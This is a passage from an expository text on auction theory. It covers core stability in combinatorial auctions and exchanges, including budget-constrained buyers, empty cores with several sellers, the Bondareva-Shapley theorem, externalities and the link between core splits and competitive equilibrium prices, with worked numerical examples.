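The stable price of exactly 3 depends on the rule that a block must make every member better off. Bidder 1 could match that price, which would leave the auctioneer no worse off and bidder 1 better off by 7. With transferable utility, bidder 1 could give the auctioneer a little of that 7, but here matching the price takes all its money. *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Bichler and Waldherr, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, therefore distinguishes the weak core, which uses this rule, from the strong core, where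 a group may block if at least one member gains and none loses. It shows that the strong core can be empty even with one seller.

In the two-licence example, a budget limit on bidder 1 reduces total value only if it is below 4. Bidders 1 and 2 must pay at least 10 between them to keep bidder 3 out, and bidder 2 will pay at most 6, so bidder 1 must be able to pay at least 4. With a limit of 5, bidder 1 can't pay its full value of 7, but the efficient allocation is still stable. With a limit of 3, bidders 1 and 2 can offer only 9 between them, so bidder 3 gets the pair for between 9 and 10, and total value falls from 13 to 10.

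Bichler and Waldherr consider it unrealistic to expect many buyers to borrow the money for a good, even when they have a valuable use for it. Their work grew out of a market for fishing rights in New South Wales with more than 600 participants. They report that buyers there often expected large long-term profits from the rights but could not raise enough money to pay for them.

### Stable outcomes with different total values

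With one auctioneer, stable outcomes exist even when bidders have budget limits. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that their auction with computer proxies reaches a stable outcome if the reported preferences include those limits. By the end, each proxy has made every offer that its bidder would prefer to the final result, so the auctioneer has turned down any deal that a blocking group could propose.

When bidders have limited budgets, however, stable outcomes can differ in total value. In an example from *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl, 2022), two bidders value an item at 6 and 10, and each has 1 to spend. If either buys it for 1, the other cannot outbid, so one stable outcome is worth 6 and the other 10. In a competitive equilibrium, each buyer gets what it likes best among the things it can afford at the going prices. *Competitive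 and Revenue-Optimal Pricing with Budgets* (2023) proves that, in the market it studies, these equilibria maximize total value among all outcomes that respect budgets, demand and supply. But neither stable outcome in the example is a competitive equilibrium, because both bidders want the item at a price of 1.

For auctions with one seller, Bichler and Waldherr propose capping each value at the bidder's budget and choosing the allocation with the highest total of capped values. If the winners pay those capped values, the auctioneer receives as much as any group could pay, so no group can block the outcome. If several allocations tie, the auctioneer picks the one with the highest uncapped value. In the example above, that is the outcome worth 10.

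This method always finds a stable outcome but can miss a better one. The values in one of their two-seller examples show this when a single auctioneer owns both goods. Bidder 1 wants one good, values A at 2 and B at 10, and has 3 to spend. Bidder 2 values only B, at 2, and can pay 2. The total capped value is highest, at 4, when bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B, and the uncapped total is then also 4. But selling B to bidder 1 for 3 is also stable and has a total value of 10. Bidder 1's payoff is then 7, and no other deal can raise it without lowering the auctioneer's revenue. Bidder 2 alone can offer the auctioneer only 2, which is less than the 3 that bidder 1 pays.

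Pricing rules can cause a similar problem even without budget limits. Suppose an auctioneer has two identical licences and must charge the same price for each. Bidder 1 values one at 7, bidder 2 values one at 2, and neither wants a second. Selling a single licence to bidder 1 for 7 is stable, since selling both would require a price of at most 2 and bring in at most 4. Selling both for 2 each is also stable, because bidder 1 then has a payoff of 5 and won't agree to pay more. The first outcome has a total value of 7, and the second has a total value of 9. If the auctioneer could set separate prices, it could improve on the first outcome by selling one licence to bidder 1 for 6.5 and the other to bidder 2 for 1, and all three would gain.

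Grosz and Vanoli (2026), in *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments*, study this kind of restriction in markets with several sellers. They let only some participants, such as the buyers, pay each other outside the market. With common prices, such limits can make stable outcomes less valuable than the best allocation. They prove that with fully personalized prices, the limits don't change which outcomes are stable. So core outcomes are efficient even if bidders can't compensate each other directly, provided that each bidder can be charged its own price and has enough money.

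### Budget limits with several sellers

When several sellers own the goods, budget limits can be more damaging. In an example from Bichler and Waldherr, buyer 1 values a good at \$10 but has only \$1, and buyer 2 values one at \$9. Seller 1 will accept any price, while seller 2 wants at least \$4. Total value is highest, at \$15, if buyer 1 trades with seller 1 and buyer 2 with seller 2. But seller 1 and buyer 2 would both gain by trading with each other at a price between \$1 and \$4. Buyer 1 can't afford seller 2's good, so the stable outcome has only the trade between seller 1 and buyer 2, worth \$9.

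When buyers have limited budgets, sometimes no outcome is stable. Suppose one seller has item A and another has item B. Buyer 1 values the pair at 10 but can pay at most 3, and buyer 2 values either item at 4 but can pay at most 2. If buyer 1 gets both items, at least one seller receives no more than 1.5, and buyer 2 can offer that seller more. If buyer 2 gets one item, the sellers receive at most 2 between them, and buyer 1 can offer them 3. Without the budget limits, buyer 1 could pay 4 for each item, and that outcome would be in the core.

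Buyers may also need to report their budgets for the market to find a stable outcome. Suppose buyer 1 values A at 4 and B at 10 and can spend 4, while buyer 2 values them at 2 and 3 and can spend 3. If they can submit only bids that they could pay, buyer 1 bids 4 on each item. The market then maximises the total of the bids by giving A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, an outcome worth 7. Buyer 1 and the seller of B would rather trade with each other. If the market knew the values and budgets separately, it could choose the stable outcome worth 12. Bichler and Waldherr mention that Google's auction for television advertising let buyers report both.

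Even with that information, the best stable outcome is hard to compute. Without budget limits, a single auctioneer can first find the efficient allocation and then look for core payments, which always exist. With budget limits, the most valuable allocation may have no stable payments, so the auctioneer must search over allocations and payments together. Bichler and Waldherr prove that in markets with several sellers, finding the most valuable core outcome or showing that the core is empty is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. Roughly, this is a step harder than problems such as large sudokus, where finding a solution may take very long but checking one is quick. Here, even checking a proposed outcome requires showing that no group could do better by making a deal among themselves.

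In their 2018 experiments, Bichler and Waldherr simulated markets for airport time slots. With 11 bidders and 24 slots, they solved only 3 of 50 cases within five minutes on a laptop. When they considered only blocking groups of up to five members, they solved 48. They argue that outcomes stable against these smaller groups may be stable enough in practice, because participants would also struggle to find larger groups. But only 8 of those 48 outcomes were stable against groups of every size, so the restricted check protects against blocking much less than the core does.

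Batziou and colleagues ask whether the problem becomes easier in markets like Shapley and Shubik's assignment game, where each buyer wants only one item. Without budget limits, an auction with rising prices can quickly find an efficient core outcome while giving buyers a reason to bid truthfully. Batziou and colleagues adapt this auction so that it always ends in the core, but the auctioneer may have to decide which buyer to exclude from an item. In one of their examples, buyer 1 values A at 10 and has a budget of 3, buyer 2 values B at 11 and has a budget of 1, and buyer 3 values A at 5 and B at 3 and has plenty of money. At prices of 3 for A and 1 for B, buyer 3 likes both items equally, and the other two can't pay more. Excluding buyer 1 from A gives a total value of 16, while excluding buyer 2 from B gives 13. The auctioneer can't tell which choice is better from the buyers' responses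 to prices. Some sequence of choices always leads to the best core outcome, but finding that outcome is NP-complete even if the auctioneer knows every value and budget.

When buyers have limited budgets, no rule can always choose a core outcome and always make honest reporting each buyer's best choice. Suppose three buyers each value either of two items at 10 and have 1 to spend. In any core outcome, two of them buy an item for 1 and gain 9, while the third gets nothing. If the third claims to have 2, it must win an item in any core outcome for the reported budgets, since it could otherwise outbid one of the winners. It still pays only 1, because if it were charged more, it could offer slightly over 1 to the seller of the other item, which sells for 1. The buyer therefore gains 9 by exaggerating its budget, and it can afford the price.

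### Whose value counts

Total value includes only what the auctioneer and the bidders gain. Suppose bidder 3 in the two-licence example values the pair at 14 instead of 10, because with both licences it would have no competitor and could charge its customers more. Every core outcome then gives it both licences, at a price between 13 and 14. If competition between bidders 1 and 2 would save customers 5, splitting the licences would be worth 18 to everyone affected. But the customers are not players, so no coalition's value includes their 5, and nobody has a reason to block the outcome because of it.

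A government auctioneer can correct for this by including the customers' benefit of 5 in its own value, $u_0(x)$, for an allocation $x$ that splits the licences. The split is then worth 18 and is the only efficient allocation. But the government has to estimate the benefit of competition before the sale, and bidder 3 has a strong incentive to dispute the estimate.

Total value also counts a unit of money equally, whoever gains it. The claim that a budget limit wastes 5 when the good goes to bidder 2 depends on comparing bidder 1's value of 10 with bidder 2's value of 5. Batziou and colleagues contrast this approach with the tradition of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose followers reject such comparisons between people and consider only whether a change could help someone without hurting anyone else. By that test, selling to bidder 2 for 4 is no worse than selling to bidder 1 for 3, because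 moving the good from either bidder to the other would make the current owner worse off.

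## Why the core is never empty with one auctioneer

A market with several sellers and buyers on limited budgets may have no stable outcome. With one auctioneer a stable outcome always exists, and when utility is transferable it takes only a few lines to find one. Choose an efficient allocation and charge every winner its full value. The auctioneer then receives all of $w(N)$ and the bidders receive nothing:

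$$\pi_0 = w(N), \qquad \pi_i = 0 \ \text{ for every bidder } i$$

These payoffs add up to $w(N)$, as the core requires. A coalition without the auctioneer receives zero, which is all it could create, because its members have no goods to trade. A coalition $S$ with the auctioneer receives $w(N)$, which is at least the $w(S)$ it could create, because a coalition's value never falls when bidders join it. So no coalition can block. In the two-licence example, this is the outcome in which bidders 1 and 2 pay 7 and 6.

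Maniyar uses this split to show that the core is never empty when there is a single seller. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) makes the same argument for procurement auctions, in which an operator buys from the bidders. If the operator chooses the cheapest combination of offers and pays each bidder exactly its cost, no group of bidders can offer the operator a better deal.

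Bidders gain nothing from this outcome, so it serves here only to prove that the core is not empty. The core often contains outcomes that are better for them, such as payments of 5.5 and 4.5 in the two-licence example. Ausubel and Milgrom's proxy auction provides a second proof, because it always ends in the core for the reported values. Neither proof requires the goods to be substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never makes a bidder want less of another. Milgrom (2007), in *Package Auctions and Exchanges*, points out that when goods are not substitutes, a competitive equilibrium typically does not exist, but the core is still not empty.

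### Balanced weights

The construction proves that a core outcome exists but doesn't show why having only one auctioneer matters. A theorem about all games with transferable utility explains this. Olga Bondareva published it in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley published it independently in 1967.

Imagine that players can divide their time among several coalitions. Coalition $S$ operates for a fraction $\lambda_S$ of the time and creates $\lambda_S\, w(S)$. The weights $\lambda_S$ are balanced if none is negative and they use up each player's time exactly:

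$$\sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S = 1 \quad \text{for every player } i$$

If every weight is 0 or 1, the players are split into separate groups. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) therefore calls balanced weights "fractional partitions". In the two-licence example, the auctioneer could spend half its time with bidders 1 and 2 and half with bidder 3, while each bidder spends its remaining half alone. This would create $\tfrac12 \cdot 13 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 11.5$, which is less than the 13 all the players can create together.

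The Bondareva-Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if no such time-sharing beats full cooperation:

$$\sum_{S} \lambda_S\, w(S) \le w(N) \quad \text{for all balanced weights}$$

Game theorists call a game with this property balanced. It's easy to see why every game with a core outcome must be balanced. Take a core split $\pi$, multiply each coalition's constraint by its weight, and add the results:

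$$\sum_S \lambda_S\, w(S) \le \sum_S \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i = \sum_{i \in N} \pi_i \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S = \sum_{i \in N} \pi_i = w(N)$$

The other direction uses linear programming, the study of how to maximise or minimise a sum subject to linear constraints. Ask for the smallest total payoff that would satisfy every coalition:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i \in N} \pi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \ge w(S) \ \text{ for every } S$$

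The core is non-empty exactly when this minimum is no more than $w(N)$, the amount available. The minimum equals the optimal value of the dual linear program, which maximises $\sum_S \lambda_S\, w(S)$ over all balanced weights. So if no balanced weights make this sum exceed $w(N)$, then $w(N)$ is enough to satisfy every coalition.

According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva used this kind of duality argument, while Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derives the theorem from a result in finance that links the absence of riskless profits to the existence of consistent asset prices. There are infinitely many balanced weights, but *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) explains that a finite list of inequalities is enough to check them all. Listing these inequalities for any number of players remains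 an open problem.

For an auction with one auctioneer, nobody has to check the list. Only coalitions with the auctioneer have positive value, and the weights on all the coalitions that include the auctioneer add up to 1. The weights on the productive ones therefore add up to at most 1, and none of them is worth more than $w(N)$:

$$\sum_S \lambda_S\, w(S) = \sum_{S \ni 0} \lambda_S\, w(S) \le w(N) \sum_{S \ni 0} \lambda_S = w(N)$$

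In other words, the auctioneer has only one unit of time, and no coalition can use it to create more than $w(N)$.

Shapley's better-known result, that the core of a convex game is never empty, does not apply here because auction games generally aren't convex. In a convex game, a player always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In the two-licence example, however, bidder 1 adds 7 to the auctioneer alone but nothing to the auctioneer and bidder 3.

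### Three owners instead of one

Suppose there are three goods, A, B and C, and three buyers. Buyer 1 wants the pair AB, buyer 2 wants BC, and buyer 3 wants AC. Each buyer values any bundle that contains its pair at 1 and any other bundle at 0. Any two pairs share a good, so only one buyer can get its pair, and the maximum total value is 1 whoever owns the goods at the start.

If each good has a different owner, a trade requires one buyer and two owners. Put a weight of one half on each of the three possible trading groups. Each owner belongs to two groups, which uses up its time. Each buyer belongs to one and spends the other half alone. The weighted total is

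$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac32 > 1$$

so the core is empty. The trouble is easy to see in a series of offers. Say buyer 1 buys A and B for 0.5 each. Buyer 3 can then offer 0.6 to the owner of A and 0.3 to the owner of C, and keep 0.1. This leaves the owner of B with nothing, so buyer 2 can offer 0.5 to that owner and 0.4 to the owner of C. Now the owner of A has nothing and will accept 0.3 from buyer 1, who can offer the owner of B 0.6. Everybody who joins a new deal gains from it, and there is always another deal to make.

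If a single auctioneer owns all three goods, each trading group consists of the auctioneer and one buyer. Weights of one half on all three groups aren't balanced, because the auctioneer belongs to every group and the weights add up to one and a half instead of one. The core now contains exactly one split, in which the auctioneer receives 1 and the buyers receive nothing. If a buyer had a positive payoff, the auctioneer could sell to one of the other two for slightly more.

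Lindsay (2017), in *Shapley Value Based Pricing for Auctions and Exchanges*, explains that auctions always have a core because no group can create anything without the seller. The seller does not have to own everything for this to hold. If one person owned A and B and another owned C, the first would still be part of every possible trade, since each pair includes A or B. Giving that person the whole value of 1 would satisfy every coalition.

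The three-owner example has the same structure as a simpler game in *The Stable Fixtures Problem with Payments* (2015). Three players can form pairs, each pair is worth 1, and each player can be in only one pair. Whichever pair forms, the player left out can offer one of its members a larger share, so the core is empty. The core can still be empty when players can have several partners, and the paper constructs an example for every fixed number of partners per player.

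The core can still be nonempty when there are many owners. Shapley and Shubik proved that their assignment game, in which each buyer wants one house, always has a nonempty core. The core in the three-owner example is empty partly because the goods are indivisible. If each buyer could use half of both goods in their pair and get half the value, the total would rise to 1.5, and paying each owner 0.5 would be stable. Rostek and Yoder assume perfectly divisible goods and diminishing returns, and in their model, where bidders can both buy and sell, the core is nonempty even when the goods are not substitutes.

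### Detecting an empty core in an exchange

A combinatorial exchange is a market with package bids and several sellers. DFG's *Pricing in Combinatorial Exchanges*, the final report of a German research project, names day-ahead electricity markets as a prime example. Bikhchandani and Ostroy showed that the core of an exchange can be empty. In *Core and pricing equilibria in combinatorial exchanges*, Bichler and Waldherr (2017) later introduced a linear program that detects when this happens.

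The program chooses among all possible allocations to maximise the gains from trade, which are the buyers' values minus the sellers' values for what they give up. Its dual assigns a payoff to every trader and a price to every package, which can differ from trader to trader. It also contains an extra payoff, $\pi_a$, that belongs to no trader. The dual minimises the sum of all these payoffs under the following conditions, with the empty package priced at zero:

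- Each buyer's payoff is at least its value minus its price for every package.
- Each seller's payoff is at least its price minus its own value for every package.
- In every possible allocation, the buyers' payments exceed the sellers' receipts by at most $\pi_a$.

We can think of $\pi_a$ as the profit of a middleman who handles every trade. In any optimal solution, the traders' payoffs and $\pi_a$ add up to the maximum gains from trade. If some optimal solution has $\pi_a = 0$, the traders can divide all the gains among themselves without any group wanting to leave, so their payoffs are in the core. If $\pi_a$ is positive in every optimal solution, the core is empty.

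In the three-owner example, each buyer and the two owners it needs must together receive at least $1 - \pi_a$. Adding this up over the three groups counts each owner twice and each buyer once, and the sum must be at least $3(1 - \pi_a)$. But all six traders share only $1 - \pi_a$, so the sum can't exceed $2(1 - \pi_a)$. Both conditions can hold only if $\pi_a = 1$. The middleman then charges buyers 1 for a pair and pays owners nothing, keeping everything just as a single auctioneer would.

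The test is exact, but the program can be very large because it has a variable for every possible allocation. With 20 goods and 9 buyers, each good can go to any buyer or stay unsold, so there are $10^{20}$ allocations. Bichler and Waldherr use more compact formulations for practical problems.

An exchange with an empty core still has to set prices. In their 2018 version, Bichler and Waldherr base them on the least core, which minimises the largest gain available to any blocking group. In the three-owner example, one buyer pays 1 for its pair and each owner receives a third, including the owner whose good stays unsold. A blocking group then receives two thirds in total and could create 1 on its own, so it would gain only a third by leaving. If organising a separate deal costs more than that, the outcome may last. Lindsay instead uses a payment rule that doesn't depend on the core. It shares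 the gains according to each winner's average contribution to groups of other traders, so it always determines payments, though some group may still be able to do better.

Lindsay also mentions an argument by Sjostrom that merchants and shipowners faced an empty core in ocean shipping. Shipping conferences, which set prices and quotas for their members from the late nineteenth century, may have been a response. Suppose two shipowners each have a ship that holds two cargoes, a voyage costs 1, and three merchants each gain 1 if their cargo travels. One full ship creates $2 - 1 = 1$, and two ships with three cargoes create $3 - 2 = 1$. Any shipowner and any two merchants can therefore create as much as all five players together. In a core outcome, they must receive all of it, and the other two players must receive nothing. But every player is outside some such group, so all five would have to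 receive nothing, which contradicts the total gain of 1. The core is therefore empty. If the shipowners acted as one seller, that seller could take the whole gain and leave the merchants with nothing, and no group could block this outcome.

### When another participant lowers the total value

The existence proof assumes that a coalition can always leave a bidder out of the trade and create as much value as it could without that bidder. Suppose a club that sells memberships must admit everyone who takes part in the sale. Member 1 values membership at 7, but only at 4 if member 2 also joins, because the club becomes crowded. Member 2 values membership at 1. The owner and member 1 can create 7 together, while all three can create only 5. The owner and member 1 must receive at least 7, which leaves member 2 with at most $-2$. Member 2 can get 0 by not taking part, so the core is empty even though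 one owner controls the club.

The weights that show this are 1 on the coalition of the owner and member 1, and 1 on member 2 alone. If the club could turn member 2 away, all three players together could also reach 7, and the core would be nonempty. A rule that forces the auctioneer to serve every participant can therefore leave no stable outcome, a problem that the power to refuse bidders removes.

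### When bidders care who else wins

A more serious problem arises when the winner harms other bidders. In *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996), the seller has one indivisible good, such as a patent, and any winner may reduce the other bidders' profits. A bidder's value for the good is then hard to define, because it depends on who would win otherwise. If a firm would earn 5 from a patent, lose 4 if one rival got it and lose 1 if another did, it would pay up to 9 to beat the first rival but only 6 to beat the second.

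Coalition values become ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose firm 1 would earn 10 from a patent, and firms 2 and 3, which have no use for it, would each lose 3 if firm 1 bought it. A coalition of firms 2 and 3 is then worth 0 if the auctioneer keeps the patent and $-6$ if firm 1 buys it. The core therefore depends on how a group that leaves expects the remaining players to act. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) describes several possible assumptions. For example, the group might expect the remaining players to form a single coalition, or it might assign a probability to each way they could divide into coalitions.

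Jehiel and Moldovanu use the most cautious assumption, that outsiders will respond in the way that hurts the group most. This makes groups least willing to leave, so outcomes are more likely to be stable. The set of stable outcomes under this assumption is called the α-core, and if it is empty, so is the core under any other assumption.

The core is empty in the patent example. Selling to firm 1 is efficient, since it creates a net value of $10 - 6 = 4$. But if the price is below 6, firms 2 and 3 can pay the auctioneer more than that price not to sell. If the price is above 4, firm 1 makes a profit of less than 6, and firms 2 and 3 can pay it more than its profit not to buy. Every price is below 6 or above 4, so none is stable. Firm 1 could compensate its rivals for their losses, but then it and the auctioneer would gain by trading without the compensation. If there is no sale, firm 1 and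 the auctioneer gain by making one.

The proof by construction fails here because adding the harmed firms to a coalition lowers its value. The auctioneer and firm 1 can create 10 on their own, ignoring the damage, while all four players together can create only 4. If firm 1 earned 14 instead of 10, any price from 6 to 8 would be stable.

In general, Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that the α-core is non-empty only if some bidder's profit is at least twice the total harm it would cause, and no group of other bidders could gain by buying the good from the seller for one of its members. Their 2005 survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, describes a related way for the core to be empty. The efficient winner and some other bidders may gain by moving the good to one of those others, at the expense of a bidder outside the group. For example, suppose firm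 1 would earn 10 and cause firm 2 a loss of 2, while firm 2 would earn 9 and cause firm 3 a loss of 5. Firm 1 is the efficient winner, because the three firms' total is 8 if it wins and 4 if firm 2 wins. But firms 1 and 2 together get 8 if firm 1 wins and 9 if firm 2 wins, so with the auctioneer's help they can gain by having firm 2 win at firm 3's expense.

Some later work finds core outcomes in auctions of this kind by restricting what groups can do. Jehiel and Moldovanu discuss Ranger's version of the proxy auction, whose outcome is always in a "core", and explain that Ranger's definition rules out payments between bidders. Jeong (2020), in *On the core of auctions with externalities*, distinguishes deals in which bidders pay more from deals in which they refuse to pay, and shows that the core is non-empty if bidders cannot refuse. In the patent example, firms 2 and 3 could then no longer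 pay firm 1 to withdraw, and any price from 6 to 10 would be stable.

Jeong argues that bidders in high-stakes auctions are unlikely to refuse because they care about their reputations, and that the law could stop them if necessary. This is plausible once a company has made a binding bid, but a company can also decide not to bid. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of two established firms that have no use for a patent, but would each lose more if a new competitor got it than the patent is worth to that competitor. Either firm would buy the patent to keep the competitor out, but each would prefer the other to pay, so one of them may gain by staying away. They see a similar motive in the takeover fight for the mineral water company Perrier. The French food group BSN gave up its own attempt and sold its shares to Nestlé, apparently because it feared the rival Agnelli group more.

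## Turning a division of utility into payments and prices

With one auctioneer, and bidders who care only about their own packages, the core always contains at least one utility split. But a split is only a list of payoffs, and an auctioneer has to tell each bidder what it has won and what it owes. To find the payments, take a core split $\pi$ and any efficient allocation $x^*$, and charge each bidder its value minus its payoff:

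$$p_i = v_i(x_i^*) - \pi_i$$

Each bidder then receives $\pi_i$, and the auctioneer receives what is left of the total value:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = w(N) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i = \pi_0$$

It remains to rule out negative payments, which would mean that the auctioneer pays somebody to take a licence. Hartline and colleagues do this with the core constraint for everyone except bidder $i$. That group must receive at least $w(N \setminus \{i\})$, so bidder $i$ can receive at most $w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\})$. If bidder $i$ left, the others could still keep the packages they have in $x^*$, which are worth $w(N) - v_i(x_i^*)$ to them, so $w(N \setminus \{i\})$ is at least that much. Together, these two facts give

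$$\pi_i \ \le\ w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\}) \ \le\ v_i(x_i^*)$$

and the payment $v_i(x_i^*) - \pi_i$ can't be negative. A loser's package is worth zero, so the same bound holds its payoff and its payment at zero.

In the two-licence example, the split $(10;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, with the auctioneer's payoff first, is in the core. Bidder 1 pays $7 - 1.5 = 5.5$ for licence A, bidder 2 pays $6 - 1.5 = 4.5$ for licence B, and bidder 3 pays nothing.

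The proof can fail for a split outside the core. The split $(2;\ 8,\ 3,\ 0)$ also adds up to 13, but bidder 1 would have to pay $7 - 8 = -1$. The auctioneer and bidders 2 and 3 get only 5 in this split but could create 10, so the constraint the proof needs doesn't hold. In the split $(9;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 1)$, the auctioneer would have to pay bidder 3 for losing.

Payments can also be non-negative when a split is outside the core. For example, the split $(7;\ 3,\ 3,\ 0)$ gives the Vickrey payments of 4 and 3. The coalition that blocks this split leaves out bidders 1 and 2, but the proof uses only coalitions that leave out one bidder.

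If the auctioneer has its own use for the goods, each bidder's minimum payment rises, by the same argument, to what the auctioneer loses by serving that bidder. For example, if each unsold licence is worth 2 to the auctioneer, no licence sells for less than 2 in a core outcome.

When several allocations are efficient, the choice between them doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Suppose bidder 1 values licence A at 7 and licence B at 5, bidder 2 values A at 6 and B at 4, and neither wants a second licence. Both ways of giving them one licence each create a total value of 11. The split $(6;\ 3,\ 2)$ is in the core. If bidder 1 gets A, it pays 4 and bidder 2 pays 2 for B. If they swap licences, they also swap payments, and their payoffs stay the same. Lahaie and Lubin (2025) note in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* that Vickrey auctions share this property. A bidder who wins in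 one efficient allocation and loses in another has a payoff of zero in every core split, so it pays its full value whenever it wins.

### A price for every package

A payment is the amount a bidder pays for the package it wins. Lahaie and Lubin distinguish payments from prices, which cover every package the bidder might have bought. With a full price list, a bidder can check whether it would have preferred another package.

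Lamy (2009), in *Ascending auctions*, defines a competitive equilibrium as an allocation and a price list for each bidder such that no bidder would be better off with a different package at the prices on its own list, and no other allocation would bring the auctioneer more revenue. The lists may differ between bidders, and the price of a package need not equal the sum of the prices of its goods.

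Every core split gives such an equilibrium. For bidder $i$ and any package $z$, set the price

$$p_i(z) = \max\{v_i(z) - \pi_i,\ 0\}$$

These are the lowest non-negative prices at which bidder $i$ can't gain more than $\pi_i$ from any package. For the split $(10;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, they are:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
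| Bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A package's price is zero when the bidder values the package at no more than the bidder's payoff. For example, bidder 1 could have licence B for nothing, but has no use for it.

At these prices, bidder $i$'s payoff from package $z$ is

$$v_i(z) - p_i(z) = \min\{v_i(z),\ \pi_i\}$$

This is never more than $\pi_i$. The assigned package is worth at least $\pi_i$, as the proof about payments showed, so it gives the bidder exactly $\pi_i$. No other package is better, though some may be equally good.

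To see what the auctioneer would choose, compare its revenue from every possible allocation. The largest revenue is

$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{v_i(x_i) - \pi_i,\ 0\} \;=\; \max_L \Big[\, w(\{0\} \cup L) - \sum_{i \in L} \pi_i \Big]$$

where $L$ runs over all sets of bidders. To show that the two sides are equal, first take any set $L$ and give the goods to its members in the most valuable way. The revenue is at least the value they create minus their payoffs, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Now take the allocation with the most revenue, and let $L$ be the bidders who pay a positive price in it. The revenue equals their total value minus their payoffs, and their total value can't exceed $w(\{0\} \cup L)$. So the right side is at least as large as the left.

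The core constraint for the auctioneer and the bidders in $L$ is

$$\pi_0 \ \ge\ w(\{0\} \cup L) - \sum_{i \in L} \pi_i$$

If this holds for every $L$, no allocation can yield more revenue than $\pi_0$, the revenue from the assigned allocation. The core constraints therefore hold exactly when the assigned allocation maximises revenue at these prices, so solving a single allocation problem is enough to test an outcome.

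In the table, selling A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 brings in 10, the same as selling the pair to bidder 3, and no other allocation brings in more. Under the Vickrey split $(7;\ 3,\ 3,\ 0)$, bidder 1's price for A falls to 4 and bidder 2's price for B falls to 3, while bidder 3's price for the pair stays at 10. The auctioneer would earn 7 by selling to bidders 1 and 2 but 10 by selling to bidder 3, so the assigned allocation no longer maximises revenue.

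As the only seller, the auctioneer could try to set prices itself, and the condition on what it would choose at given prices doesn't require it to behave like a small trader. At these prices, any buyer who pays a positive price gets exactly its core payoff $\pi_i$. If another allocation brought in more revenue, the auctioneer could therefore share the extra with its buyers, making all of them better off.

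### Why core splits and equilibria are the same

The converse is also true: every competitive equilibrium gives a core split. Consider the auctioneer and a set $L$ of bidders, and suppose they trade among themselves using allocation $x$. The value they create splits into what the bidders would gain at the equilibrium prices and what they would pay:

$$\sum_{i \in L} v_i(x_i) = \sum_{i \in L} \big[v_i(x_i) - p_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{i \in L} p_i(x_i) \ \le\ \sum_{i \in L} \pi_i + \pi_0$$

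At these prices, the bidders already get their best payoffs and the auctioneer its best revenue, so the group can't create more than it receives. Applying the same calculation to all the players shows that the equilibrium allocation is efficient.

The core consists of exactly the payoffs that competitive equilibria with personal package prices produce, a result that Lamy credits to Bikhchandani and Ostroy. The core is never empty with one auctioneer, so such an equilibrium always exists. Milgrom observes that a competitive equilibrium typically does not exist unless goods are substitutes, but he is referring to equilibria with simpler prices.

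Lahaie and Lubin point out that prices that support one efficient allocation also support all the others. At another efficient allocation, the bidders' gains and the auctioneer's revenue still add up to $w(N)$. At the same prices, no player can do better than before, so none can do worse either, because the sum would then fall below $w(N)$. An auctioneer can therefore publish the price lists first and break ties afterwards.

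The Vickrey payments of 4 and 3 for bidders 1 and 2 can't be equilibrium prices, because that outcome is outside the core. But Lahaie and Lubin describe how to calculate these payments from prices that support an efficient allocation when all the bidders take part and when any one of them is missing. A winner's Vickrey payment is the most revenue the auctioneer could earn from the other bidders at these prices, minus what those bidders would pay for their assigned packages. In the two-licence example, prices equal to the bidders' full values meet this condition. Without bidder 1, the auctioneer could earn 10 from bidder 3, and bidder 2's price for B is 6, so bidder 1 pays $10 - 6 = 4$.

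### The linear program behind the prices

Bikhchandani and Ostroy found the equivalence by writing the allocation problem as a linear program. de Vries, Schummer and Vohra (2005), in *On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects*, use a version with two kinds of variables. The weight $\delta_x$ is 1 if the auctioneer chooses allocation $x$, and $y_i(z)$ is 1 if bidder $i$ receives package $z$. With inequalities in place of equations, which doesn't change the maximum, the program is

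$$\begin{aligned}
\max \quad & \sum_{i} \sum_{z} v_i(z)\, y_i(z) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & y_i(z) \le \sum_{x:\, x_i = z} \delta_x && \text{for every bidder } i \text{ and package } z \\
& \sum_{z} y_i(z) \le 1 && \text{for every bidder } i \\
& \sum_{x} \delta_x \le 1
\end{aligned}$$

with no negative variables. The first constraint prevents a bidder from receiving a package unless the chosen allocation assigns it to that bidder. The program allows fractions, such as half of one allocation and half of another, but these don't help. A mixture of allocations is worth only their weighted average, which can't exceed the value of the best one. The maximum is therefore $w(N)$.

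The dual program has one variable for each constraint above. They are the prices $p_i(z)$, the bidders' payoffs $\pi_i$ and the auctioneer's payoff $\pi_0$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min \quad & \pi_0 + \sum_{i} \pi_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \pi_i \ge v_i(z) - p_i(z) && \text{for every bidder } i \text{ and package } z \\
& \pi_0 \ge \sum_{i} p_i(x_i) && \text{for every allocation } x
\end{aligned}$$

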